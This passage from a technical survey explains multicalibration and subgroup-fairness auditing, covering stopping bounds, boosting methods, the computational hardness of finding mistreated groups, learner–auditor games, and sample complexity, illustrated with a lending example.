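With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.05, the worst-case limit on the number of corrections, 1/(α⁴γ), is 200,000, leaving out the constant. Halving α multiplies the limit by 16, and halving γ doubles it. A typical run may need far fewer corrections, as the example with four corrections shows. A run would reach the limit only if every correction fixed the smallest allowed gap in the smallest allowed set, which here contains one person in 2,000. Such a correction lowers the squared error by 0.000005, again leaving out the constant. The first correction in the example lowered it 9,000 times as much.

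The limit does not depend on the number of groups, so it is the same for two groups as for the 87,440 conjunctions that twenty yes-or-no attributes allow. Finding a group to correct may take much longer in the larger class, however. The limit also does not depend on p*, so the proof needs no assumption about how outcomes arise.

Multiaccuracy takes fewer corrections, because the algorithm can shift the scores of whole groups instead of separate bins. The limit on the number of corrections is then of order 1/(α²γ), or 2,000 for the same α and γ. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues credit this simpler procedure to a 2009 paper in complexity theory by Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan.

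### A predictor built from a list of rules

The stopping proof also limits how complicated the final predictor can be, because each correction is a single rule of the form "if this person is in group S and has a score in bin v, add δ". The predictor from the example starts everyone at 0.5 and applies four such rules in order.

The circuit for a rule consists of a copy of the circuit that identifies the group, plus some gates to compare and add numbers. If every group in the class has a circuit of at most s gates, chaining all the rules gives a circuit of size O(s/(α⁴γ)), where O(·) means "up to a constant factor". So for any p* and any such class of groups with a share of at least γ, there is an α-multicalibrated predictor of that size.

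The true probabilities, p*, may be far more complex than a multicalibrated predictor. If each of a million applicants had a probability unrelated to everyone else's, writing down p* would take a table with a million entries. The predictor doesn't need to represent differences between applicants that the group class can't detect.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe the resulting circuit as "only slightly larger" than those for the groups. This is reasonable in complexity theory, where the main concern is that the size doesn't grow with the number of groups or the complexity of p*. But with α at 0.1 and γ at 0.05, the allowed factor is again 200,000, which is not slight in ordinary terms. The theorem is also useful only if the groups have short descriptions. A circuit for a randomly chosen subset of the population would essentially have to list the members, so s would be about as large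 as the population.

### Reusing the same data

A lender has to estimate outcome rates from a sample of past applicants. One moderately large sample would be enough if the lender could list every rate in advance, such as the share of steady renters who repay. But the algorithm chooses which rates to estimate based on earlier estimates. For example, it estimates the rate for self-employed applicants with a score of 0.8 only because an earlier estimate led it to move some of them to that score.

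This makes it easy to fit noise. Suppose every applicant has a 50% chance of repaying and nothing in the files predicts who will. In any sample, some small groups will have repaid much more often by luck, and the algorithm will raise their scores. People who belong to several of these groups may get several increases. In the sample, people with high scores will have repaid more often, because the algorithm used their outcomes to decide whose scores to raise. New applicants with the same scores will still repay only half the time, and no check on the original sample can reveal the problem.

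The lender could avoid this by collecting a fresh sample for every correction, but that would take a lot of data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead use differential privacy, a method developed for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's record. A randomized computation is differentially private if changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. Its results can't depend much on the chance features of a particular sample, so they also hold approximately for the population. Other researchers had recently proved that this is true even when each question about the data depends on earlier answers.

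To make the algorithm private, the paper has it guess the outcome rate for each set of people instead of asking for it. The guess is the set's current average score. A separate mechanism that holds the data replies that the guess is close enough or, if it isn't, gives a noisy estimate of the true rate. A reply of "close enough" reveals very little about the sample. The noisy estimates reveal much more, but each one leads to a correction, and the proof that the algorithm stops limits the number of corrections.

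Ignoring constants and logarithms, with α and λ at 0.1 and γ at 0.05, this method needs about 140 times as much data as answering questions fixed in advance, while using fresh samples could take 200,000 times as much. Overfitting is still a practical concern, and Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) note in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that the 2018 algorithm easily overfits.

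### Does protection cost accuracy?

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that multicalibration comes at "virtually no cost" to a predictor's usefulness. Their accuracy theorem compares a multicalibrated predictor with any chosen set of benchmark models, such as a bank's neural network or all small decision trees. It states that some α-multicalibrated predictor x satisfies

E[(x − p*)²] < E[(h − p*)²] + 6α,

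where h is the benchmark model with the lowest squared error. To find x, the algorithm adds each model's score bins to the group class. For example, everyone to whom the neural network gives a score between 0.6 and 0.7 becomes a group.

For most practical values of α, this guarantee is too weak to support the claim. At α = 0.05, it allows a loss of accuracy of 0.3. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 is never more than 0.5 away from the true probability, so its squared error against p* is at most 0.25. Even if the best benchmark were perfect, the theorem would therefore allow x to be worse than this constant predictor. The bound can rule this out only if α is below about 0.042. At α = 0.01, it still allows an extra squared error of 0.06, equivalent to every score being off by 24 percentage points, and the limit on the number of corrections (for γ = 0.05) grows to two billion.

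A stronger lemma in the same paper shows that large corrections improve accuracy. If x is α-multicalibrated on the score bins of h, then

E[(h − p*)²] − E[(x − p*)²] ≥ E[(x − h)²] − (4α + λ).

The left side is the improvement in squared error, and the first term on the right is the average squared change in the scores. To see why the inequality holds without the last term, consider people to whom h gives a score v and x gives a score u. If x is calibrated among them, their average true probability is u, so replacing v with u lowers their squared error by exactly (u − v)². For example, if a lender replaces a score of 0.5 for everyone with 0.8 for steady renters and 0.2 for the rest, the average squared change is 0.09. If the new scores are the true probabilities, the squared error also falls by 0.09. The last term again weakens the result for realistic tolerances. With α and λ both at 0.01,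 it is 0.05, so the lemma guarantees an improvement only if the root-mean-square change in scores exceeds about 0.22.

The stopping proof gives a better reason to expect little loss. If a bank starts the algorithm from its own model and the estimated outcome rates are accurate, every correction lowers the squared error. Only the final rounding can raise it, and rounding changes each score by at most λ. However, this argument applies only to the average over everyone. In the example, the first correction made the scores of self-employed steady renters worse. If the class had not contained the self-employed, the algorithm would have left those scores at 0.8.

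### Boosting: correcting many groups at once

Boosting methods build an accurate predictor by combining many weak ones, each only slightly better than a trivial guess. The 2018 algorithm already works this way, because it adds up many small rules. In *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023) make the connection explicit and replace the search for a single group with ordinary regression.

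For each score, the LSBoost algorithm runs a regression on the outcomes of the people with that score, using a class of functions such as linear functions or regression trees. It replaces the old scores with the regressions' predictions, rounds them, and repeats until a round reduces the squared error by less than a set minimum. One round can correct the predictions for many groups at many scores.

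LSBoost relies on an equivalence that Globus-Harris and colleagues prove for any class that includes all rescaled and shifted versions of its functions. A predictor is multicalibrated on such a class exactly when, among people with the same score, no function in the class predicts outcomes with a lower squared error than the score. Violations can therefore be found by running a regression among people with the same score.

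LSBoost stops within 2B/α rounds, where B limits the squared size of the functions (1 for functions that mark group membership) and α limits the average squared calibration error, weighted by group size. To keep the average gap within 0.1 in every group with a 5% share, α must be (0.05 × 0.1)², or 0.000025. The limit is then 80,000 rounds, with about 80,000 possible scores and a separate regression for each score in use. The worst case therefore still takes a great deal of computation, although standard software can now perform each step.

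Globus-Harris and colleagues also show that a multicalibrated predictor must be as accurate as the data allow if and only if the class meets a weak-learning condition. The condition requires that whenever the true probabilities predict better than a constant on some set of people, a function in the class also predicts better than a constant there, if only slightly. In the earlier example where the outcome depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, conjunctions of up to k − 1 attributes fail this condition, which is why a score of 0.5 for everyone is multicalibrated. Even a class with very many groups can fail. If the groups are randomly chosen subsets, a constant score is still approximately multicalibrated, because membership in a random subset reveals nothing about outcomes.

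### The groups searched and the groups protected

A boosting algorithm can protect more groups than it searches. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) distinguish the audit class, which the algorithm searches for corrections, from the class on which the final predictor is multicalibrated. They show that if the algorithm could run forever, the predictor would be multicalibrated on every function that sums of corrections can approximate.

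Adding up corrections gains little when the groups come from a fixed list. Corrections for women and for steady renters, for example, only add up to other weighted combinations of those groups. With decision trees, however, the sum can make much finer distinctions than its parts. A tree with two levels of questions divides people into at most four cells, but a sum of ten such trees can divide them into as many as 4¹⁰, or about a million. An auditor who searches only small trees can therefore end up protecting groups that no single small tree describes.

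In practice, the algorithm has to stop. Ye and Li show that the remaining error for a function in the larger class is then proportional to the function's size, so the guarantee covers only functions below a chosen size. The guarantee also depends heavily on their assumption that each search finds a correction whose correlation with the remaining errors is at least a fixed fraction of the best available in the larger class. If a search of small trees misses a pattern that only a sum of many trees can express, the algorithm may stop too early and leave the corresponding group unprotected.

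Under this and some technical assumptions, the squared error approaches its limit at a rate of at least 1/B, where B is now the number of rounds. With limited data, however, Ye and Li find a trade-off between calibration and accuracy, and they recommend stopping early to control overfitting. They also simulate outcomes that depend on five continuous attributes and two yes-or-no attributes representing sex and ethnicity. In these simulations, random forests, which average many decision trees, often had a lower squared error than a linear model but could have larger average errors within groups.

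### When ordinary training is enough

Most machine learning models learn by minimizing a loss such as squared error, without reference to groups. Even the model with the lowest squared error in its family can violate multicalibration. Every violation offers a correction that would lower the error, but the corrected model may be outside the family that the training searches. Logistic regression, for example, passes a weighted sum of the attributes through a fixed curve. The best such model may not be calibrated even on the whole population, because the correction it needs may be impossible to write in that form.

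*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that neural networks mostly avoid this problem. A network consists of connected nodes that each perform a simple calculation. If one network with n nodes computes the scores and another with k nodes identifies a group, possibly using the scores as well, then a network with n + k + 2 nodes can compute the corrected scores.

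Let OPT(n) be the lowest squared error that any network with n nodes can reach. Suppose the best such network has a multicalibration error above β, weighted by group size, on some group that a k-node network can identify. Correcting this error gives a network with n + k + 2 nodes and lowers the squared error by more than β², so OPT(n + k + 2) is more than β² below OPT(n). But OPT lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as networks grow, so it can't fall by this much very often. Błasiok and colleagues conclude that at most (k + 2)/β² sizes n are "unlucky". At every other size, the network with the lowest squared error is multicalibrated up to β.

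For groups that ten nodes can identify and an error of 0.1, at most 1,200 sizes are unlucky. Because the error is weighted by group size, guaranteeing an average gap of at most 0.1 in a group with a 5% share requires β = 0.005, which allows up to 480,000 unlucky sizes. Nobody knows in advance which sizes these are, but a small penalty for each extra node during training avoids them all. Błasiok and colleagues also study a simpler family, functions that depend on at most n of the attributes, and prove that even multiaccuracy can fail there at on the order of k/β² sizes. No better proof could therefore remove the exceptions for that family.

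These results concern what networks can represent. They assume unlimited data and a training procedure that always comes close to the lowest possible error. They do not cover methods used in practice, such as stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that fairness comes "for free" with optimization.

*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same connection between violations and squared error in a method that standard software can run. The method fits a sum of small trees to the remaining errors of an existing model. In each tree, one question is about the model's score and the other is about group membership. Training needs no score bins, so there is no λ to choose.

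Their guarantee is that the multicalibration error is at most √(ε₁ + ε₂), where a second run of the procedure would lower the squared error by at most ε₁ and rounding the scores for testing raises it by ε₂. The theorem does not ensure that ε₁ is small, but a user can estimate it by running the procedure again. Because of the square root, a small bound requires a much smaller ε₁ + ε₂. If a second run would lower the squared error by only 0.0001 and rounding adds nothing, the bound is 0.01. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, this allows an average gap of 20 percentage points between scores and outcomes.

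## Proofs about computation: searching for the worst-treated group

Every algorithm in the previous section has to find groups with wrong scores. Correcting a group's scores takes little computation once the group is found. The search takes most of the running time, and in a rich class it can take too long to be practical.

### Sixty-four million groups

Suppose a lender records 100 yes-or-no attributes for each applicant. A conjunction of up to four conditions requires a specific value, "yes" or "no", for each of up to four of these attributes.

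| Conditions | Ways to choose the attributes | Ways to set them | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 4 | 19,800 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 8 | 1,293,600 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 16 | 62,739,600 |
| Total | | | 64,053,200 |

The basic algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues checks the groups one by one, so its running time is proportional to their number. If each check takes a millisecond, one pass through 64 million groups takes about 18 hours. Even confirming that a predictor needs no corrections takes a full pass. Allowing six conditions raises the count to 79 billion and the time for one pass to two and a half years. With no limit on length, a conjunction can require, exclude or ignore each attribute, which gives 3^100 groups, or about 5 × 10^47. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

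Some simple classes are infinite, such as the class of linear threshold functions, also called halfspaces. Each function gives every attribute a weight, adds up a person's weighted attributes and includes everyone whose total exceeds a cut-off, as a points-based credit score does. The weights can be any numbers, so nobody can list all the groups.

A cleverer search might find a badly treated group without checking every group. Both founding papers show that such a search is equivalent to a well-studied problem in learning theory.

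### Weak agnostic learning

For this problem, let c(x) be 1 for members of a group and −1 for everyone else, and give each person a label ℓ(x) between −1 and 1. The correlation between c and the labels is E[c(x)ℓ(x)]. If every label is 1 or −1, a correlation of 0.1 means c(x) equals ℓ(x) for 55% of people.

A weak agnostic learner has two thresholds, ρ and τ, with ρ ≥ τ > 0, and receives a random sample of labelled people. If some function in the class has a correlation above ρ with the labels, the learner must return a function h whose correlation with the labels is above τ. In the version that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use, h can be any function with values between −1 and 1, and need not describe a group in the class. The learner is "agnostic" because its guarantee does not require the labels to follow any function in the class, and "weak" because h only has to be slightly better than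 chance.

### Turning a calibration error into labels

To find a miscalibrated group, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues take one score bin at a time. They first make sure that the average score in the bin matches the average outcome for everyone in it. They then label each person in the bin with half the difference between outcome and score, (y − p(x))/2, and everyone outside it with 0.

If the scores in this bin are too low for some group, the group's members in the bin have positive labels on average. Since the labels in the bin add up to about zero, non-members there have negative labels on average. Both facts raise the correlation between the group's function and the labels. This correlation equals the share of the population in both the group and the bin, times the error in those people's scores. If the scores are too high for the group, reversing the sign of every label gives the same result.

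The lender gives all 1,000 applicants a score of 0.5. Those who repay get a label of 0.25 and those who default get −0.25. Among the 500 steady renters, 400 repay and 100 default, so their labels add up to 75. The labels of the other 500 add up to −75, which becomes +75 when multiplied by c, because c is −1 for them. The correlation is therefore 150/1,000, or 0.15, which equals the steady renters' share (0.5) times their error (0.3).

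The algorithm can use the function h that a learner returns even if h matches no group in the class. Adding ηh(x) to the scores in the bin, for a small step size η, lowers the squared error by at least 4ητ − η². With η = 2τ, the reduction is at least 4τ², so by the same argument as before, the algorithm stops after at most 1/(4τ²) such steps. A fast weak agnostic learner therefore gives a fast algorithm for multicalibration.

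The learner has to be very sensitive, though. With α and λ at 0.1 and γ at 0.05, the theorem requires a ρ of at most 0.000025. For labels of 1 and −1, the learner must therefore detect a function that is right 50.00125% of the time. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues did not try to optimize these numbers. Their result describes how the running time grows and gives little guarantee about the time for a particular dataset.

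### Turning a multicalibrated predictor into a learner

They also prove that no other method of achieving multicalibration can avoid the learning problem. Suppose someone has a fast multicalibration algorithm and receives labels of 1 and −1 that correlate with some unknown group in the class. That person can treat the labels as outcomes, run the algorithm with scores between −1 and 1, and guess each individual's label from the sign of the score.

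If the labels are unbalanced overall, guessing the same label for everyone already gives a correlation, so the argument only needs to cover balanced labels. The unknown group must then have an average label above zero, and calibration within the group means that its average score is also above zero. Calibration over the whole population means that people with a score of 0.3, for example, have an average label of about 0.3. The correlation between the guesses and the labels is therefore about the average absolute value of the scores, which can't be near zero if the group's scores are not. If the group is too small for multicalibration to protect, guessing −1 for everyone works almost as well as the group's own function.

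With the errors included, the guesses meet the learner's requirement for any τ up to the smaller of ρ − 2γ and ρ/4 − 4α. Since ρ is at most 1, the second is positive only if α is below 1/16. The theorem therefore does not settle whether multicalibration is easier at a looser tolerance, such as the 0.1 used in the examples here.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues combine this result with the cryptographic assumption that pseudorandom functions exist. These functions are quick to compute, but no fast algorithm can tell them apart from random ones. The researchers conclude that, for some constant t > 0, any algorithm that works for every class and every p* takes time at least on the order of |C|^t, where |C| is the number of groups. This rules out a running time that grows only with the logarithm of |C|, but it still allows large savings. If t were 1/2, for example, 64 million steps could fall to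 8,000.

### Auditing decisions

Kearns and colleagues prove a parallel theorem for subgroup parity. If a group has an unusual acceptance rate, membership in it helps predict whom the classifier accepts. Suppose the classifier accepts half the population, and let a be the group's share of the population and β the gap between its acceptance rate and the average. Someone who guesses that the classifier accepts all members and refuses everyone else (or the reverse, if the group's rate is low) will be right for a fraction 1/2 + 2aβ of people, where aβ is the quantity that the parity condition limits.

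In the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, Black women have a share of 0.25 and a gap of 0.5, and the product of the two is 0.125. If we guess that the classifier refuses Black women and accepts everyone else, we are right about all Black women and two-thirds of the others. That is 75% of the population, which equals 1/2 + 2 × 0.125.

Conversely, if a function in the class predicts the decisions better than chance, then either the group it marks or everyone outside that group has an unusual acceptance rate. Auditing for parity is therefore weak agnostic learning in which the decisions are the labels and the protected attributes are the only inputs. The same argument works for false positive rates when restricted to people without the outcome. The main difference from multicalibration is that the auditor must return a group in the class, so the learner can't return an arbitrary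 function.

### Why even simple classes are hard

Kearns and colleagues used this equivalence to apply earlier hardness results to auditing. They conclude that for conjunctions, linear thresholds and bounded-degree polynomial thresholds, there are populations for which no algorithm can audit either kind of parity in polynomial time. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

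*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves one of those earlier results. Even when some conjunction agrees with 99% of the labels in a dataset, finding a halfspace that agrees with 51% is NP-hard. Giving everyone the more common label already agrees with at least 50%. So if P ≠ NP, the standard assumption that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve, no polynomial-time algorithm can find such a halfspace for every dataset of this kind. Every conjunction is also a halfspace, so the result covers auditors who must name a group of either kind.

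The theorem concerns conjunctions of any length. If each has at most four conditions, the number of conjunctions grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of attributes, so checking them all is slow but takes polynomial time.

Multicalibration needs only a learner that may return any function, and the theorem does not cover such learners either. Hardness results for them rest on other assumptions. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) assumes that no fast algorithm can refute random K-XOR formulas. Such a formula is a long list of random equations, each stating whether an odd or even number of K variables are "yes". Refuting it means proving that no choice of values satisfies many more than half of the equations. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, relies on a better understood assumption about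 lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The assumption is that, for some lattices, no fast algorithm can even roughly estimate the shortest distance between two points. For conjunctions, Feldman and colleagues point out that a learner free to return any function could also learn rules made of several conjunctions joined by "or". Learning such rules was a major open problem when they wrote.

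### Data that follow a bell curve

All these results concern the worst possible data, and real data may be easier to search. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, consider one of the best-behaved cases, where the attributes are independent and each follows a bell curve (Gaussian data). They first search groups defined by homogeneous halfspaces, whose boundary passes through the centre of the data. For any fixed ε, their algorithm finds a group whose disparity (its share of the population times its gap in acceptance rate) is within ε of the largest, in time polynomial in the number of attributes. Other researchers have shown how to test whether data have the properties such algorithms need. If the data pass and the audit finds no serious disparity, the auditor can certify that none exists among these groups. However, each group contains exactly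 half the population, so the certificate does not cover small minorities.

Hsu and colleagues prove that auditing is hard even on Gaussian data if the boundary can lie anywhere, assuming that a problem called Learning With Errors takes close to exponential time. In this problem, somebody multiplies known random numbers by secret weights, adds the results and a little noise, and reveals only the total's remainder after division by a fixed number. The task is to tell a list of such remainders from random numbers.

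The proof turns each remainder into a decision by accepting if the remainder is in the lower half of its range. If the remainders are random, the decisions have nothing to do with the attributes, and every halfspace has the same acceptance rate. If they come from secret weights, acceptances and refusals alternate in thin stripes across the data. When two halfspaces face each other and overlap only within a stripe of acceptances, almost everyone in the overlap is accepted, so the two halfspaces can't both have an average acceptance rate. A fast auditor would therefore solve Learning With Errors even if it could only report whether an unfair group exists.

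Huang and Juba (April 2026) extended this hardness to homogeneous halfspaces in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*. Under the same assumption, which they call widely believed, no polynomial-time auditor can come within 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c) of the largest disparity, where d is the number of attributes and c is any positive constant. This is consistent with the 2024 algorithm, which keeps ε fixed as d grows, because the new limit shrinks with d, though very slowly.

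None of these assumptions has been proved. A fast algorithm for Learning With Errors would remove the known obstacle for Gaussian data, but the result of Feldman and colleagues would still hold as long as P ≠ NP.

### When a search finds nothing

Standard methods such as logistic regression and boosting often work well on problems that are hard in the worst case. The equivalence proved by Kearns and colleagues holds for each dataset separately, so any method that solves the learning problem on a lender's data can also audit that lender. If the audit finds an unfairly treated group, anyone can confirm the result by comparing acceptance rates in new data.

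A mistreated group may exist even if the search finds none. This can happen with the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. A linear regression that predicts its decisions from race and sex gives both attributes a weight of zero, because neither alone is related to the decision. The regression therefore predicts a 50% chance of acceptance for everyone and identifies no group. Yet the classifier always refuses Black women, a group that either a conjunction or a halfspace can define.

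Hsu and colleagues point out that regression, which several experiments have used as a search tool, is not guaranteed to find a harmed group even in principle. An integer-programming solver can instead search for the worst-treated group by ruling out many candidates at a time. Such solvers can take exponential time, and rounding errors or shortcuts in ruling out candidates can make them wrongly report that no harmed group exists. An audit that finds nothing is therefore evidence only about the groups its search method would have found.

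### A game between a learner and an auditor

Training a classifier that satisfies subgroup parity takes more than a search for groups, because equalizing one group's false positive rate can make the classifier less accurate or upset another group's rate. Kearns and colleagues look for the most accurate classifier that satisfies the condition by setting up a game between two algorithms. The learner chooses a classifier. The auditor chooses a group and a direction (false positive rate too high or too low), or no group at all. If the auditor chooses a group, the learner pays

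classification error + C × (disparity − ε),

where the disparity is the quantity limited by the parity condition, measured in the chosen direction, ε is the allowed amount and C sets the size of the penalty. If the auditor chooses no group, the learner pays only the classification error. The learner tries to minimize the payment and the auditor tries to maximize it. The auditor's best move is to name the group with the largest disparity if it exceeds ε, and otherwise to name none.

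The learner may use a mixture of classifiers, drawing one at random for each decision, so two identical applicants can get different answers. At an approximate equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than ν by changing strategy, the learner's error is at most 2ν above that of the best mixture that satisfies parity, and no disparity exceeds ε by more than (1 + 2ν)/C. The second guarantee is weak unless C is large. Kearns and colleagues set C to 10 in their experiments, which allows an excess of at least 0.1. The guarantee therefore cannot rule out the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, which has a disparity of 0.0625 when outcomes are a coin flip.

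The two algorithms approach an equilibrium by playing many rounds. In each round, the learner uses Follow the Perturbed Leader, which adds random noise to the losses from all earlier rounds and picks the classifier with the lowest total. The auditor then finds the worst-treated group under the learner's current mixture of classifiers.

This converges because the learner's regret shrinks. Regret is the difference between the learner's average loss and that of the best single classifier against the same sequence of groups, and after T rounds it is at most proportional to 1/√T. Let V be the learner's loss at equilibrium. Against any mixture of groups, some classifier has a loss of at most V, so the learner's average loss is at most V plus the regret. Because the auditor chose the worst group in every round, the average of all the learner's mixtures has a loss no greater than the learner's average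 loss on any single group. The averaged mixture's loss is therefore at most V plus the regret for every group.

The number of rounds is polynomial but can be very large. For 10,000 people, ν = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof gives about 15 million rounds, each with many searches. In each search, every person has a weight, and the goal is to find the function in a class that includes people with the lowest total weight. This problem is equivalent to agnostic learning and is hard in the worst case, but the theorem assumes that both players can solve it perfectly.

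For their experiments, Kearns and colleagues switched to a simpler method called fictitious play, in which each player responds to an equally weighted mixture of the other's past moves. This method needs only one search per player per round and no random noise, but it loses the bound on the number of rounds. It is guaranteed to reach equilibrium only in the limit, and only if the searches are perfect. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression in place of perfect searches, and the method still came close to converging on their data.

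### How far a predictor is from multicalibration

An auditor may also want to know how much a predictor's scores would have to change to make it perfectly multicalibrated. In *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* (Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science conference, ITCS, 2026), Derhake, Devic and colleagues study the smallest average change that would achieve this, which they call the distance to multicalibration. The largest error in any group can be a poor guide to this distance. In one of their examples, a predictor is almost calibrated in each of two groups, but halving the remaining error would require very different scores.

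No finite amount of data is enough to estimate this distance in general, even with unlimited computing time. The proof uses three equally common kinds of people, A, B and C, with true probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 + δ. One group consists of A and B, the other of B and C, and the predictor gives everyone a score of 0.5. If δ is zero, both groups have an outcome rate of 0.5, so the predictor is perfectly multicalibrated and the distance is zero. If δ is even slightly above zero, the second group's rate is 0.5 + δ/2. B belongs to both groups and can't have a score of 0.5 in one and 0.5 + δ/2 in the other, so only the true probabilities are perfectly multicalibrated, and the distance jumps to just over 0.3. For any finite sample size, some positive δ is too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

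The jump occurs because the definition allows no error. With δ at 0.001, the score of 0.5 is off by only 0.0005 in the second group, which any practical tolerance would allow. The usual multicalibration error therefore hardly changes. Derhake and colleagues find the same problem with the distance to calibrated multiaccuracy.

Derhake and colleagues propose two alternatives. One smooths out the jumps by taking the largest distance that results from tiny changes in the true probabilities. The other requires calibration on every intersection of groups as well as on the groups themselves. In the example, B becomes a group of its own and must have a score of 0.2, so the distance is about 0.3 whether or not δ is zero. They prove that the two alternatives give the same number whenever every person belongs to at least one group. For almost all true probabilities, the original distance equals this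 number too.

To compute it, an auditor can sort people into cells, so that people in the same cell belong to exactly the same groups, and add up how far the scores in each cell are from calibration, weighted by the cell's size. But k groups can produce as many as 2^k − 1 cells. Suppose everyone has a score of 0.5, and either that is everyone's true probability, or people in half of the cells are certain to have the outcome and people in the other half are certain not to. An auditor can't tell these cases apart without seeing at least two people from the same cell. With k groups, this can take a sample on the order of 2^(k/2) people, or about a million for 40 groups.

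If there are few cells and none is very small, a sample of manageable size is enough for an estimate, but the guarantee is loose. With eight cells and an estimate of 0.001, the true distance could still be above 0.35.

For a rich class, the new measure is far stricter than multicalibration. Intersections of the 64 million conjunctions include every complete combination of the 100 attributes, so only p* meets the requirement exactly, as with a class that contains every group.

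## Proofs about data: how many examples a richer class needs

A lender with unlimited computing time could check every group in a class, but would still have to judge each one from a limited number of past applicants. A larger class contains more groups whose repayment rate in the sample is unusual by chance, so the lender needs more examples to tell real errors from random variation.

### Ten times as many groups, a few hundred more examples

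Suppose the lender chooses one group, such as steady renters, before looking at the data, and uses a random sample of n applicants to estimate the share of all applicants who belong to the group and repay. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the share in the sample is off by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). For t = 0.05, this bound falls to 5% at 738 applicants.

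With several groups, the chance that at least one estimate is off by more than t is at most the sum of the chances for each group. Having ten times as many groups therefore multiplies this limit by ten. But the limit shrinks exponentially as n grows, so another 461 applicants bring it back to 5%. For the 64 million conjunctions from the previous section, the lender needs 4,333 applicants, about six times as many as for one group. The number of applicants needed grows in proportion to log|C|/t², where |C| is the number of groups.

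This logarithm measures how long the groups' descriptions are. Twenty-six yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of the 64 million conjunctions. Singling out a circuit with 1,000 gates on 100 attributes can take about 22,000 answers, because they must specify each gate's type and two inputs. The same calculation gives about three million applicants for the class of all such circuits, and nearly six billion for circuits with a million gates.

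The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs more examples than this because it chooses its queries as it runs. Ignoring constants, their bound is log|C|/(α^5.5 γ^1.5), where α is the error allowed within a group and γ is the smallest protected share. The bound still grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

### Infinite classes, and classes that can fit anything

For an infinite class such as the halfspaces, log|C| is infinite, so richness is measured instead by the VC dimension, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced. It is the size of the largest set of people from which the class can pick out every possible subset. The class of groups "everyone with an income above some cut-off" can pick out the richer of two people but never the poorer one alone, so its VC dimension is 1. Halfspaces on 100 attributes have a VC dimension of 101. A finite class can't pick out more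 subsets than it has groups, so the VC dimension of the 64 million conjunctions is at most 25.

In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth (2026) replace an infinite class with a finite list of groups. Each group in the class must match some group on the list except on a small share of the population, so a predictor that is accurate on the list is nearly as accurate on the class. If the class has VC dimension p, a list of about (1/ε)^p groups is long enough, up to constants in the base and exponent. The logarithm of the list's length is proportional to p, apart from a factor of log(1/ε), so p replaces the log|C| used for a finite class.

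A richer class is meant to protect more groups, but the guarantee disappears when its VC dimension is as large as the sample. Suppose the class can pick out every subset of 1,000 past applicants whose repayments were coin flips. One of its groups is then exactly those who repaid. Two corrections give this group a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, so the predictor passes the check for every group in the class on this sample. But each new applicant's score is 50 percentage points away from the true probability of repayment.

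A lender can limit this risk by choosing among a family of models that it fixes in advance. Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, study how many examples are needed for the sample error to be close to the true error for every model in such a family. Their proof relies on enough people being in every relevant combination of group and score range, and the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of models. With that many examples, the lender can reliably check every model in the family, but it may find that none of them passes.

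### From ε⁻⁷ to ε⁻³

Finding a predictor that passes takes more data than checking one. For years nobody knew how much more, partly because researchers had measured multicalibration error in different ways. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina et al., 2026) converts the earlier results to size-weighted expected calibration error (ECE), where each group's ECE times its share of the population must be at most ε. The table gives the order of each result in this measure, leaving out constants and logarithms, and its value at ε = 0.05.

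| Result | Scores | Examples | Order | At ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, 2018 algorithm | fixed | enough | ε⁻⁷ | 1.28 billion |
| Randomised methods, 2022 and 2023 | random | enough | ε⁻⁴ | 160,000 |
| LSBoost, 2023 | fixed | enough | ε⁻¹⁰ | 10 trillion |
| Best earlier method with fixed scores, 2023 | fixed | enough | ε⁻⁶ | 64 million |
| Collina and colleagues, April 2026 | random | enough | ε⁻³ | 8,000 |
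| Collina and colleagues, April 2026 | either | necessary | ε⁻³ | 8,000 |
| Noarov and Roth, June 2026 | fixed | enough | ε⁻³ | 8,000 |

The exponent is 7 because setting both α and γ to ε in the 2018 bound adds the exponents 5.5 and 1.5. Ignoring groups with a share below γ is harmless in this measure because their size-weighted error cannot exceed γ. The conversion puts LSBoost at a disadvantage because its own guarantee limits a squared error, and an average gap of 0.05 corresponds to a squared error of 0.0025.

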